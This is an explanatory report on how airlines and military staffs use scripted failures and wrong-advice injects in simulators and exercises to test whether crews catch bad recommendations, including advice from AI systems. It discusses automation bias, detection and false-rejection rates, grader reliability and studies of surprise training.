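# Testing scrutiny of AI advice with scripted failures in flight simulators and military staff exercises

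## What a scripted failure is, and what it can test

Airlines train and examine pilots in flight simulators, and armed forces train headquarters staffs in exercises where software or a few role-players stand in for the troops, the enemy and the local population. In both, the people running the session introduce problems scripted in advance to see how the participants respond. An instructor might start a simulated engine fire, or a controller might hand a staff officer a message about a wrecked bridge. Such a scripted failure, message or event is called an *inject*. Injects mostly test whether a crew or staff can cope, but an inject can also be false or carry bad advice, and then it tests whether anyone notices.

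That use matters more now that commanders take advice from AI systems. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes military decision-support software that can propose courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff puts to its commander. It also cites reporting that US Central Command used the AI system Maven Smart System extensively in the war against Iran, and that information reached senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. A commander working at that pace presumably has little time to check the system's output.

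Every inject has an author, a messenger and an expected response. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Master Scenario Events List (MSEL) Inject Form*, a blank form for exercise planners, has boxes for the planned and actual time, who delivers the inject, who receives it, its content, and the action the planners expect. An MSEL is the timed list of injects that drives a staff exercise. The training department writes the script at an airline, while in a military exercise this is done by exercise control, often called the white cell, whose members also play outside parties. The scriptwriters know the *ground truth*, which is what is actually true in the scenario, but the crew or staff being exercised (the training audience) does not. The State of Oregon's *Controller/Evaluator Handbook*, a template for emergency exercises, has a section where planners record the ground truth so that all controllers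 and evaluators start from the same understanding.

Scripted failures are run away from live operations partly for safety. In *Airmen certification*, a rulemaking text, the US Federal Aviation Administration argued that simulators let pilots practise critical emergency procedures more safely than they could in an aircraft. Simulators also help in testing scrutiny because the people running the session know whether the advice was right, and they can give the same advice to fifty crews. On a live flight, if a crew turns down a recommended diversion and lands somewhere else, nobody finds out whether the recommended airport would have been suitable.

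### The airline and military forms

The simplest airline use of scripted failures is the proficiency check, a periodic test in which a pilot performs set manoeuvres and handles set failures to a standard. The US rule *Proficiency checks*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a captain to have passed one within the past twelve months in the type of aircraft to be flown, and to have completed either a check or an approved simulator course within the past six. *Appendix F to Part 121* of the same code requires a takeoff in which the most critical engine fails just after the aircraft passes the speed beyond which it is too late to stop, and an approach flown by hand with one engine out. It also lists emergencies the examiner may choose from, including fire in flight, smoke and rapid decompression. Because these requirements are published, the candidate knows roughly what is coming, though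 the examiner also assesses judgement, including what the pilot does where no procedure exists.

Line-oriented flight training (LOFT) dates from the mid-1970s and is closer to ordinary work. A full crew flies a normal airline trip in the simulator, and problems arise along the way without the instructor interrupting. For pilots about to move from the simulator to passenger flights, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) required at least four hours of LOFT, including one strictly normal flight from gate to gate and another with abnormal and emergency operations. In its guidance to airlines, *Flightcrew Member Line-Operational Simulations* (2015), the Federal Aviation Administration asks crews to treat the instructor as not present, except as the voice of an air traffic controller, dispatcher or flight attendant. LOFT is not graded pass or fail, and a pilot who does badly gets more training.

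A line operational evaluation (LOE) looks much the same to the pilot, but the result counts. Airlines that train under the FAA's Advanced Qualification Program, an alternative to the standard training rules, use the LOE as their main test of proficiency, and an evaluator grades both technical and teamwork skills. Designers build the session from event sets, which are segments made up of a trigger, possible distractors and supporting events, and they write the criteria for success in each one beforehand.

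The military counterpart is the command-post exercise, in which a headquarters staff works as it would in war but directs simulated forces. In *A More Realistic Command Post Exercise*, Marine majors Yates and McDonough describe how these exercises usually run in US Marine battalions and smaller units. The staff carries out an operations order while the control team introduces events from the master scenario events list (MSEL), and an event may force the commander to depart from the plan. Yates and McDonough prefer computer combat models for movement, attrition and supply, and keep scripted events for matters that the models handle badly, such as dealings with civilians. They say that a script's value depends heavily on the controllers' experience, and that even a meticulous list cannot supply the realism that some training in staff decisions needs.

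### Announced failures, contradicted information and wrong advice

In an announced failure, the message is true within the scenario. For example, a fire bell rings when an engine is burning, or headquarters receives a correct report that a bridge is down. The participants have to recognise the problem, pick the right procedure and carry it out. According to the FAA guidance, in the simplest of these cases the crew has no decision left to make after diagnosis. It finds the rule and applies it, for instance by lowering the landing gear by hand.

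Another kind of scripted failure presents false information that participants can catch by checking a second source. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the engine-alerting display reported a fire that did not exist. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, although they had been reminded during preparation that five other indicators of engine fire were available. In a staff exercise, a subordinate unit could report an enemy battalion east of a river while drone pictures on a screen across the room show it still on the west bank. Airlines can include milder versions in routine training. The FAA suggests, for example, a flight whose planning papers contain an improper fuel load for the crew to correct.

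Wrong advice that looks sound is harder to catch, because no single gauge or picture shows the error. Suppose weather closes the destination and a planning aid recommends an alternate airport. The airport is open and within range, and its runway is long enough on an ordinary day. But an earlier brake fault has lengthened the aircraft's stopping distance, and the aid's calculation leaves the fault out, so the aircraft will run off the end if it lands there. Or suppose a planning system offers a staff a course of action with two attacks, each well timed and well supported, that both depend on the same artillery battalion at the same hour. Every separate fact in the recommendation may be correct, so somebody has to redo part of the reasoning to catch the error.

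A *wrong-advice inject* is any inject in which a person or system gives participants a recommendation that the controllers know is wrong. This category can overlap with contradicted information, since a gauge beside the bad advice may plainly disagree with it, letting participants spot the error at a glance. Errors in AI advice are probably more often hard to spot. Kahn and colleagues observe that current AI errors are often plausible but false outputs rather than obvious breakdowns.

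Wrong advice that looks sound is also hard to script. The FAA gives the choice of an alternate airport as an example of a problem with no book solution, and says in its guidance that a well-designed event may have several reasonable answers. Such events suit training in judgement but not scoring whether crews detect bad advice. Unless the scenario is written so that the recommended option clearly fails, a crew that accepts the advice may have made a defensible choice.

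Handling announced failures well is weak evidence of competence with the other two kinds. A crew that believes every warning and acts on it at once will respond correctly to each real engine fire, but will also shut down a healthy engine whenever the message is false. An examiner who sees only real fires can't distinguish this crew from one that checks the other indicators first, and may score the trusting crew higher if speed is rewarded. Similarly, skill at spotting contradictions is weak evidence of skill at questioning advice that looks sound. A staff officer who routinely compares reports with drone pictures will catch the misplaced battalion, but may never ask whether one artillery unit can support two attacks.

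### Errors and rates

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy or the other evidence warrants. *Automation Bias*, a study of pilots in computerised cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, described people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias leads to *commission errors*, in which people act on a system's wrong output, and *omission errors*, in which they fail to act because the system gave no prompt. To test for omission errors, the controllers start a fault and keep the alert from sounding.

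Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, measured how people respond in the laboratory when an aid misses an event and when it gives a wrong directive. Eighty students flew a simple simulation on a desktop computer, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and responded to waypoints on a map. Half of them had an aid that prompted them whenever something needed a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could err but the other instruments never did. Out of 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong directive on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same events. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, even though instruments they knew to be right contradicted them, and only one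 of them followed none.

Overestimating the aid does not explain this, since the students put its accuracy at about 82 per cent when it was 94. Relying on it was also reasonable overall, as the aided group got about 89 of the 100 events right and the unaided group about 84. Skitka's report gives two possible explanations for commission errors. People may never look at the other instruments, or they may look and discount what they find. Aviation Today suggests a third for pilots, self-doubt. A pilot who has not been following events closely may assume that he has fallen behind, rather than that the computer is wrong. These explanations call for different training, but a score sheet that records only the final action does not show which one applies.

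The *detection rate* is the share of wrong advice that people catch, and the *false-rejection rate* is the share of sound advice that they turn down. Neither rate means much alone, because a crew that refuses all advice has a perfect detection rate but gets no benefit from the adviser. In Skitka's experiment, the aided students caught about 35 per cent of the wrong directives. They responded correctly to 83 of the 88 sound prompts, so their false-rejection rate cannot have been much above 6 per cent.

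Rejecting good advice can also do harm. Kahn and colleagues call it *algorithm aversion* when people reject an algorithm's recommendation in favour of their own judgement, which they may do even with evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. Their example is the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the combat system aboard the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own incorrect judgement. Experiencing a system's errors can make people more likely to reject its advice. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes an experiment in which student pilots complied less with warnings of conflicting air traffic as the warning system became more prone to false alerts. An exercise in which all the advice is bad could therefore teach participants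 to distrust advice in general, and give them high scores for doing so.

### From rehearsal to operations

A crew or staff that catches a planted error in rehearsal has shown at least that it can catch that sort of error when it expects trouble. That expectation is a large part of why it is hard to infer how the same people will treat an AI system's advice in operations. The FAA guidance describes many pilots in simulator sessions as "hypervigilant in their search for cues", waiting for the kind of event that would surprise them on a real flight. Airlines can reduce this effect, although pilots will still know they are in a simulator. The FAA asks airlines to update scenarios at least once a year and, under normal circumstances, never to give a pilot the same one twice.

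A missed error may be more informative than a caught one, because people who overlook a planted error while watching for one would probably also overlook it during routine work. This inference could still be wrong, since participants may dismiss something odd as a quirk of the simulation or try less hard when nobody can get hurt.

Errors are also far more common in rehearsal than in daily use. A session of a few hours has to include some to test scrutiny at all, while a good advisory system might be right for weeks. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera, who reported in a 2016 survey of the research that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids of constantly high accuracy than with aids whose accuracy varied. If the same holds for AI advisers, catching an error in rehearsal is least reassuring when the real system seldom errs.

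## How airlines build and grade a simulator evaluation

ATA's *Line Operational Simulations* (1994), a working paper from the trade association of US airlines, set out most of the method that airlines use to build a line operational evaluation (LOE). The FAA took much of its 2015 guidance, Advisory Circular 120-35D, from that paper. The association's working group attributed at least 70 per cent of airline accidents and incidents over the previous twenty years to weaknesses in crew coordination, workload management and decision making. Airlines call the teamwork skills that an LOE grades *crew resource management*. The term covers how well the pilots use the people, equipment and information available to them, including whether they question a doubtful instruction.

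### From an incident report to a script

Designers first decide what the session should test, pairing a teamwork category such as workload management with a technical objective such as landing on one engine. They then search for real incidents that called for both. The FAA points them to a reporting database that NASA runs, the airline's own incident reports and recorded flight data. Airlines in the Advanced Qualification Program commonly build next year's scenarios from last year's voluntary safety reports. This keeps the scenarios realistic, but it probably under-represents cases where crews followed wrong advice without noticing the error, because pilots can't report those cases.

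The designers turn each incident into an event set by choosing its trigger and distractors, and they draw the supporting events mostly from routine work in that phase of flight. The FAA's sample scenario is a winter flight out of Seattle, divided into eight event sets. At the gate, an engine fails to spin up properly on the first attempt, but this doesn't affect the rest of the flight once the crew has dealt with it. In cruise, the airflow through an engine's compressor breaks down, and the crew has to manage the consequences until the plane is parked. The crew runs the checklists, rules out a return to Seattle, calculates the time and distance to Eugene, Oregon, and lands there on the other engine.

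The designers next choose the behaviours that the evaluator will look for. The FAA wants these to be narrow enough to leave little room for opinion. For example, the evaluator might record whether the first officer reported the aircraft's weight and balance at the right time, rather than judge "communication" in general. The designers list the expected actions for each event in the script, much as the planners of a military staff exercise do. For an LOE, they also describe unsatisfactory performance. On the winter flight, this includes failing to prepare for the rapidly rising terrain near the departure runway.

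All pilots should get equally difficult tests, so the designers score every event for difficulty. One airline in the FAA guidance uses a five-point scale on which an automatic landing with both engines running gets 1, a bomb on board gets 4 and wind shear gets 5. An unreliable speed indication gets 3, the same as a change of runway. The designers add up the scores and swap events until the total falls within an agreed range, for example 35 to 45. This scale has no separate score for how hard a fault is to notice. An airspeed reading that drifts slowly from the true speed would test scrutiny much harder than one that drops to zero, though both might score 3.

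At least two crews then fly the draft scenario. The crews often disagree with the experts about which behaviours matter, and the designers revise the scenario. The FAA has to approve a line operational evaluation (LOE) before the airline uses it.

### One event set from trigger to grade

*Crew State Monitoring and Line-Oriented Flight Training for Attention Management* (Stephens, Prinzel and colleagues) describes a simulated flight that ended with a wrong instruction. Twelve airline crews flew it at NASA's Langley Research Center in 2016. NASA's designers used the FAA circular as a reference but built the flight for research on attention, not as a graded LOE.

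By the last event set, the crew has landed at Memphis after a difficult flight that included a hydraulic failure. Air traffic control tells the crew to stop on the taxiway and call ground control. The trigger is the taxi clearance that follows. Depending on where the aircraft left the runway, the cleared route either crosses another runway without permission to cross or an instruction to stop short, or leaves out a taxiway. Both versions sound almost right. The aircraft is stopped, no traffic is waiting for it, and the controller says the crew can start when ready. Pilots normally read a clearance back at once and then check the route against the airport chart, often while the aircraft is rolling.

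About half of the crews accepted the clearance without cross-checking it. One crew taxied onto the active runway before stopping and calling the tower. The event is close to a wrong-advice inject, but a clearance is an instruction from someone with authority, so pilots may trust it more than they would a planning aid.

Stephens and colleagues counted an error only when a crew reached the faulty point in the route without having detected the fault. An airline evaluator would need a fuller grade sheet. The one below was made for this event and is modeled on the FAA's samples.

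| Behaviour on the constructed sheet | What the evaluator can observe | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Reads back the clearance | The radio call | Whether the pilot compared the route with anything |
| Reviews the route on the chart | Pilots looking at the chart or discussing it | Whether anyone traced the whole route or only found the gate |
| Queries the clearance | The call to ground control | Whether a check or a habit prompted the call |
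| Stops before the faulty point | The aircraft's position | When the crew first had doubts |

The first officer might silently trace the route while the aircraft taxis, find the gap and call ground control well before the junction. Under NASA's rule this crew made no error, but the evaluator may still mark the chart review as "not observed". Another crew might ask ground control to confirm every clearance and never look at the chart. If the controller responds by correcting the route, that crew scores well on the last two lines of the sheet, even though it would have kept taxiing if the controller had repeated the mistake. The sheet also has no line for needless queries about correct clearances, so evaluators can't use it to calculate a false-rejection rate.

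Evaluators may miss even the visible signs, because in an LOE the same person typically runs the simulator, plays air traffic control and grades the crew. While the pilots study the chart, the evaluator may be preparing the next radio call. *A Framework for Understanding Crew Performance Assessment Issues* (Baker and Dismukes, 2002) reproduces a grade sheet with a separate column for behaviour the evaluator missed because of other duties. A video recording would let someone check for what was missed, and the FAA recommends recording sessions where the equipment exists.

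### How far graders agree

Evaluators who watch the same crew often give it different marks. In *As Assessment of Instructor/Evaluator's Inter-rater Reliability*, Goldsmith, Johnson and colleagues showed 28 Delta evaluators a 25-minute video of a crew flying an LOE. The evaluators marked 29 actions as performed or not performed, and the researchers compared these marks with reference answers from the people who had developed the criteria. On average, the evaluators matched the reference on 79.6 per cent of the items. An evaluator who marked every action as performed without watching the video would have matched it on 79 per cent, because the crew had performed 23 of the 29 actions.

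Other measures in the study were worse. The average correlation between two evaluators' marks was 0.38, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Evaluators who watched the same few minutes of video gave the first event set overall grades ranging from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 4 (above average).

The evaluators in Goldsmith and colleagues' study tended to be too generous. They failed to credit actions the crew had performed 17 per cent of the time, and credited actions the crew had not performed 32 per cent of the time. More than a third credited the crew with anticipating a possible fuel shortage, which it had not done. Crediting actions that did not happen is a serious weakness in a test of scrutiny, where the failure that evaluators need to record is usually a missed check. Some of the disagreement may have come from ambiguously worded criteria and a new two-point scale that confused several evaluators.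 On the other hand, the evaluators only had to watch a screen, not run a simulator as well.

More recent figures are not much better. According to Halldale's *EATS Data* (2025), Frank Steiner, managing director of conavitra, presented an analysis of 2,662 ratings that instructors had given to videos with reference grades. Where the reference grade showed that a pilot needed more training, 67.7 per cent of instructors found a training need, including those who picked the wrong skill. Where it showed no need, 28.2 per cent found one. Steiner used the results to argue for more instructor training.

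Airlines train evaluators to grade consistently by having them practise on videos. Baker (2002), in *CRM Assessment*, reviewed the research on training raters and found that the best single method was to teach them what each level of performance looks like, with practice and feedback. Baker and Dismukes (2003), in *A Gold Standards Approach to Training Instructors to Evaluate Crew Performance*, turned this into a one-day course. Experienced instructors first watch videos of crews performing at several levels and agree on a grade for each event set and the behaviour that justifies it. New instructors grade the videos in the morning and discuss where their grades differed from the experts' in the afternoon. Fixed reference grades are useful because instructors in one class can agree with each other and still grade differently from the next class.

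Some airlines use evidence-based training, a newer approach in which instructors grade general competencies such as decision making. *Standardised metrics and methods for instructor concordance assurance* (Ramsdale, Lintott and colleagues, 2024), a report for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), explains that European rules require these airlines to run a programme to monitor agreement among instructors. Each airline chooses the measures and the minimum standard, subject to its national authority's agreement. Two airlines could therefore both comply while tolerating quite different amounts of disagreement.

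### Fair grades and tidy problems

Designers make the evaluator's job easier by keeping each event set narrow. Parker (2018), in *Line Operational Simulation Development Summary*, tells scenario writers to select only cues that lead to behaviour directly relevant to the objective. ATA's working group warned in 1994 against overloading the crew, and the FAA repeats the warning. If five simultaneous faults overwhelm a crew, the evaluator learns little about any one skill being graded. A string of unrelated small faults also reminds the pilots that they are in a simulator.

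Event sets mainly make evaluations fairer, because pilots examined on different days face problems of similar difficulty and the evaluator knows in advance which few behaviours to watch for. Baker and Dismukes cite research in which grading by event set was more reliable than holistic judgement, so the agreement figures would presumably be worse without event sets.

The drawback is that nearly everything odd in the session is there for a purpose, whereas many oddities on an ordinary flight turn out not to matter. Part of the skill of scrutiny is deciding which ones deserve time.

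The designers also decide before the crew arrives which behaviours will earn the grade, even when they intend no particular ending. A crew with a failing engine may reasonably choose between several airports. But a crew that protects itself in a way the designers did not foresee may get little credit for it.

Keeping the workload moderate may also remove the conditions in which people stop checking. NASA deliberately made its flight demanding. While the crews worked through a long checklist for the hydraulic failure, their navigation display showed another aircraft heading for the same point at a conflicting altitude. NASA's experts had predicted that every crew would notice it under normal conditions, but eleven of the twelve crews missed it. Stephens and colleagues also found that the crews most absorbed or startled earlier in the flight were the ones that skipped the check of the taxi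 route or did it incompletely.

The workload may not have caused the lapses. No comparison group flew a quiet version of the flight, and some crews may have been poorer monitors throughout. The pilots rated the flight's realism as very good to excellent, and 68 per cent thought the session better than their airlines' own line-oriented training, which suggests that a session can be demanding without feeling artificial.

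### Scenarios that crews already knew

A well-tested scenario takes a lot of work to produce, so airlines have a reason to reuse it. Bowers, Jentsch and Baker (1997), in *Rapidly reconfigurable event-set based line operational evaluation scenarios*, wrote that scenarios had been so complex, slow and expensive to develop that each training organisation had only a limited number. They thought some crews might have learned the contents beforehand, which would make the grades less valid and reliable.

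Leaking the scenario damages a test of scrutiny more than most other tests. If pilots hear beforehand that the taxi clearance at Memphis is wrong, they have almost nothing left to detect. Expecting an engine failure after takeoff also helps pilots, as an experiment in a Boeing 747 simulator showed, but they still have to fly the aircraft without that engine.

To address this problem, Bowers and colleagues described a research project on scenarios that trainers could quickly reconfigure, and listed questions that researchers had to answer before airlines could adopt the method. The FAA's 2015 guidance includes a practical version. Designers write two scenarios, A and B, with the aircraft in the same configuration at the start and end of each matching event set. The evaluator can then switch scenarios between any two event sets, so one crew might fly AAAAAA and another ABABAB. With six event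 sets per scenario, this gives 2⁶ = 64 different flights, but the evaluator has to master only two scenarios. The FAA can also approve event sets individually, and the airline may then recombine them without seeking approval again.

The sixty-four flights combine only twelve event sets, so a pilot who has heard about both scenarios still knows that each stage holds one of two problems. The FAA accepts some foreknowledge of this kind. In another arrangement it describes, the pilots may know that they will face one of three electrical emergencies in cruise, but not which one.

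In tests of wrong advice, designers could also give some crews correct advice. If half of the crews received a correct taxi clearance at the same point, pilots who had heard a rumour about the test would know to check the clearance but not whether it was wrong. The airline could then also measure how often crews query correct clearances.

### What current rules require

US rules require pilots to handle failures, but largely let airlines choose whether those failures are surprising or involve false information. An airline in the Advanced Qualification Program must use simulated line flights in both initial and recurrent training. In guidance that is not legally binding, the FAA advises evaluators to give no cues beyond those in the script, so a failure in an LOE normally comes unannounced. The guidance includes false indications as options, such as the unreliable speed reading on the difficulty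 scale. For sessions about automation, the FAA suggests that designers consider how well pilots recognise a failure of the autopilot or automatic throttle.

The Code of Federal Regulations requires airlines to train pilots to fly by hand after losing reliable airspeed information. That exercise is mainly about controlling the aircraft once the crew knows the readings are bad.

Evidence-based training puts more emphasis on surprise. The International Civil Aviation Organization's manual on the approach, Doc 9995, treats surprise as a separate training topic. But a surprise can be a genuine failure at an unexpected moment, so an airline can cover the topic without giving its crews false information. EASA also made evidence-based training voluntary for airlines.

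*In-seat instruction*, a technique within evidence-based training, comes closer to testing scrutiny. An instructor takes one pilot's seat and makes a planned deviation, or privately tells one of the pilots to make it, so that the other pilot has to speak up or take control. EASA cites an international expert group that considered this an effective way to give pilots reliable exposure in the simulator, and notes that Airbus and Boeing support using it to train recovery from loss of control. The error is usually in how a colleague flies the aircraft, and the instruments show it. An instructor could use the same method to pass on a plausible but unsuitable recommendation from a planning aid.

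## The same emergencies, expected and unexpected: the Boeing 747 study

A pilot taking a proficiency check has usually rehearsed the failures in it and can roughly predict when they will come. Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested how much good performance depends on knowing what to expect. In a study published in 2013, they gave eighteen active Boeing 747 pilots three emergencies in a high-fidelity simulator, first in the form used in training and then in forms the pilots had not seen before. The emergencies were an aerodynamic stall (the wing loses lift because it meets the air at too steep an angle), wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) and an engine failure.

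*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, summarises the results. All eighteen pilots responded correctly to every emergency in its practised form. When the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. Casner put this down to drills in which "people know exactly what's coming and when". Geven thought that people also have to learn to recognise an emergency in the many forms it can take, which drills leave out.

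The same pilots flew both versions, so differences in ability between pilots can't explain the gap. But the unfamiliar versions were not only unexpected; they also involved different situations. Wind shear in unusual circumstances may be harder to fly through, even for a pilot who has been warned. If the practised versions came first, as reported in the press release, tiredness could have made the later flights worse, or warming up could have made them better. No second group flew the practised versions twice to measure the effect of order. Eighteen pilots of one aircraft type are also too few to estimate how often airline pilots in general would struggle.

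Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, add that the 747 study did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised. They designed their own experiment partly to fill these gaps.

### One stall, announced and unannounced

Landman and colleagues put twenty airline pilots through the same stall twice, once after warning them and once without warning, and varied the order between pilots. Each pilot had just practised recovering from eight upsets, four of them stalls.

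For the announced stall, the researchers told the pilots that something would push them into a stall as they crossed a landmark. To hide the unannounced one, they invented a second half of the experiment, in which the pilots believed they had finished with stalls and were now judging illusions of motion. About five seconds before the landmark, while the pilot was looking down at a sickness scale beside the throttles, a simulated tailwind reduced the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds.

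The researchers scored each recovery on four criteria taken from the FAA's recommended procedure, using data logged by the simulator.

| Step in the recovery | Pilots out of 20, stall announced | Pilots out of 20, stall unannounced |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle first | 11 | 6 |
| Began by lowering the nose | 16 | 6 |
| Lowered the nose enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 | 5 |
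| Used the pitch trim to help | 9 | 3 |

Fourteen of the twenty pilots met fewer criteria when the stall was unannounced, and none met more. The average response time rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, although some of that delay must have come from looking away from the instruments. Surprise made pilots worse at following the procedure, but all twenty recovered without approaching the aircraft's critical limits.

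The pilots rated their surprise at 1.4 out of 10 for the announced stall and 8.4 for the unannounced one. Their anxiety ratings hardly differed. Researchers in this field define *surprise* as a mismatch between what someone expects and what happens, as when a pilot slowly realises that the autopilot has let the speed drop. They distinguish it from *startle*, a brief bodily reflex to something sudden and intense, such as a windscreen cracking with a bang.

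Surprise is the more relevant of the two for wrong advice, because a bad recommendation comes without an alarm, but the pilot still has to replace one picture of the situation with another to reject it. One pilot in the stall experiment described this, saying he had a different "mental image" of the coming task and "had to switch". The shaking of the control column, which warns that the wing is close to stalling, at least forced him to switch. Plausible wrong advice comes with no such warning, so an unannounced stall is probably still an easier test of recognition than a wrong-advice inject.

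### Training with unpredictable failures

In 2018, some of the same researchers published a second experiment, which tested whether less predictable training helps. Twenty airline pilots, in two groups of ten, practised for about half an hour in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The simulated aircraft handled like a light twin-engine propeller plane, a type largely unfamiliar to them. When one engine of such a plane loses power, the other makes the plane turn and roll. Below about 80 knots, the control surfaces can no longer counter this effect if the good engine is at high power.

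Pilots in both groups flew fourteen practice runs: six takeoffs with an engine failure, four low passes over a runway with an engine failure, and four low passes with a rudder failure. Pilots in the predictable group heard beforehand what would fail and how to respond, then repeated each kind of run before moving to the next. Pilots in the varied group heard only that something would fail, and got the explanation after meeting a failure once. The researchers also mixed the order of this group's runs and changed the wind, as well as when and on which side the failure occurred. The varied group took longer to identify faults during practice.

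The main test was a circuit from an airport the pilots had not used before. The right engine lost more than half its thrust during takeoff, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised each problem separately, but nobody had shown them how to land with both. One solution was to keep the speed up during the landing, and another was to use little power and descend more steeply.

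Nine of the ten pilots in the varied group landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten in the predictable group. Of the other eight in the predictable group, four came down elsewhere and four lost control. Three pilots in that group added power as they lost control of the roll, which made the problem worse. When the aircraft slowed to 80 knots near the end of the circuit, the good engine's throttle averaged 19 per cent in the varied group and 56 per cent in the predictable group.

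This effect on handling the failures is large for half an hour of practice, but the experiment did not show that the varied group recognised them sooner. Pilots who named the engine failure took about 22 seconds in the varied group and 20 in the predictable group. For the rudder failure the averages were 11 and 24 seconds, but only twelve of the twenty pilots named it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

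The researchers also ran two control tests. In one, pilots faced an announced rudder failure before and after the practice session, and the groups flew about equally well. The other was a surprise unrelated to anything the pilots had practised. From liftoff, the airspeed indicator read too low, and the error grew by one knot every second. Pilots could catch it by comparing the reading with the aircraft's pitch, rate of climb, ground speed or the feel of the controls.

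The pilots who identified the false reading took 118 seconds on average in the varied group and 136 in the predictable group, again not a significant difference. One pilot in the varied group never identified it and made an emergency landing. After two minutes, a gauge that drifts at one knot per second reads 120 knots too low, a large error when the pilots were meant to fly the circuit at 130 knots.

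The researchers included the airspeed test to check that the groups were otherwise alike, and the null result supports their view that training explains the difference in landings. The airspeed test was also the only one in which the pilots received false information, which makes it relevant to scrutiny. Varied practice with engines and rudders did not measurably help pilots spot the false information, but with nine usable times in each group, the test could have detected only a large benefit.

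The landing result has other limitations. The test came soon after the practice session, so it doesn't show whether the benefit lasts. The varied group's training was both less predictable and more diverse, and the experiment didn't separate the effects of the two. Three pilots in that group also happened to lose control of the roll during practice, which may have taught them something, though the difference in landings remained significant when they were excluded.

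### What a pass on an expected failure shows

A pilot who handles an expected failure well has shown that he can carry out the response, but not that he would have recognised the need for it without warning. Similarly, a crew that catches bad advice after being told to expect it has not shown that it would notice such advice unprompted.

Failing an unexpected event is also ambiguous, since the pilot may not have recognised the problem or may not have known what to do about it. Testing the same pilot on expected and unexpected versions helps separate these explanations. In the stall experiment, four of the twenty pilots did not begin the recovery correctly even when they knew the stall was coming, so surprise can't fully explain their difficulties. An airline that tested only with unannounced stalls might have sent those four for training in handling surprise when they mainly needed to practise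 the recovery.

The standard checks are also worth keeping because some correct responses go against instinct, and pilots need to know them thoroughly before they can use them when surprised. The FAA's *Rebuilding Stall Defenses* (2022) explains that a pilot should push the stick forward at the first sign of a stall. It quotes a specialist, Carbaugh, who acknowledged that this is difficult when the nose is already low and the aircraft is losing height. The recommendation also contradicts a technique that instructors taught for decades. Carbaugh said that training and checking policies aim to make correct and consistent responses to unexpected events as likely as possible.

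The research gives this argument some support. In an FAA-funded review, *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) pass on the advice that pilots should overlearn recovery responses until the responses take little conscious effort. Landman and colleagues did not have the means to train their pilots to full proficiency, so they accept that such training might have protected the pilots from the effects of surprise.

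The 747 study is the best evidence that fluency in drills isn't enough. The pilots performed the practised versions of the emergencies perfectly but struggled with the unfamiliar ones. Pilots with less practice might have done even worse, so the study doesn't support cutting the drills.

Surprise tests can still produce comparable grades, which defenders of standard checks might doubt. Landman and colleagues gave all twenty pilots the same unexpected stall and scored them on the same criteria. Keeping the test a surprise is harder, because their cover story would work only once on each pilot and crews could tell each other about it. An airline would probably do best to keep a standard check for how pilots respond to an emergency and add a separate, frequently changed exercise for whether they recognize one.

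### Later research for the FAA and EASA

Such an exercise is hard to grade because researchers have not settled what to measure. *Problem Solving/Decision Making and Procedures for Unexpected Events* (Pruchnicki, Key and Rao, 2019), a review for the FAA of about 400 texts on why some crews adapt to unexpected events better than others, concludes that the question is largely unresolved. It mentions response time and the variability of pilots' responses as possible measures, and traces the second idea to the 747 study. Grading by response time would also favour crews that accept bad advice at once.

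Hancock and colleagues also found no standard measure. Their review describes an attempt to count useful behaviours directly. Observers watched 17 business-jet crews fly line-oriented training sessions and recorded 208 examples of six behaviours. They saw monitoring and responding far more often than the others. Some sessions still ended in a simulated accident. The observers could not interview the crews or record the sessions, so they had little way to tell what a crew had noticed and when. The crews had also chosen their own scenarios, although they did not know exactly what would go wrong or when.

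*Startle and Surprise Effect Management* (Masson, 2026) summarises an EASA-funded project on improving how pilots react in the first moments after a surprise. The project found that surprise had made the outcome worse in over 70 per cent of the accidents reviewed. Its researchers concluded that scenario training alone cannot "inoculate" pilots against surprise, because real events are too unpredictable. The Delft results fit this fairly well, since varied practice helped with related failures but not measurably with the false airspeed reading.

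The project therefore taught a general routine called Unload, Roll, Power. Pilots first relax and breathe, then say aloud what they see, hear and feel, then think ahead and question their assumptions. The last two steps resemble what a crew should do with a doubtful recommendation. EASA tested the routine with forty volunteer pilots from the Dutch airline KLM. Masson reports that they collected information better after unexpected events, and that classroom teaching combined with simulator coaching worked better than classroom teaching alone. But the pilots were told to concentrate on performing the routine properly, so the exercise does not show that they made better decisions.

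Results from similar training are mixed. In *A Study Evaluating if Targeted Training for Startle Effect*, Gillen (2016) trained half of forty airline crews to handle a startling event, then tested all forty without their knowing what they would face. In one of the two scenarios, the crew lost reliable airspeed and altitude data at high altitude and then heard an engine fire bell. The trained crews flew significantly better. But only they had practised a high-altitude and a low-altitude event in the simulator, so ordinary practice may account for part of the gain. By contrast, *Training Startle and Surprise Management On The Flight Deck* reports a trial with 25 airline pilots in which a short routine of flying the aircraft, breathing and checking had no significant effect on flying performance, stress or mental effort.

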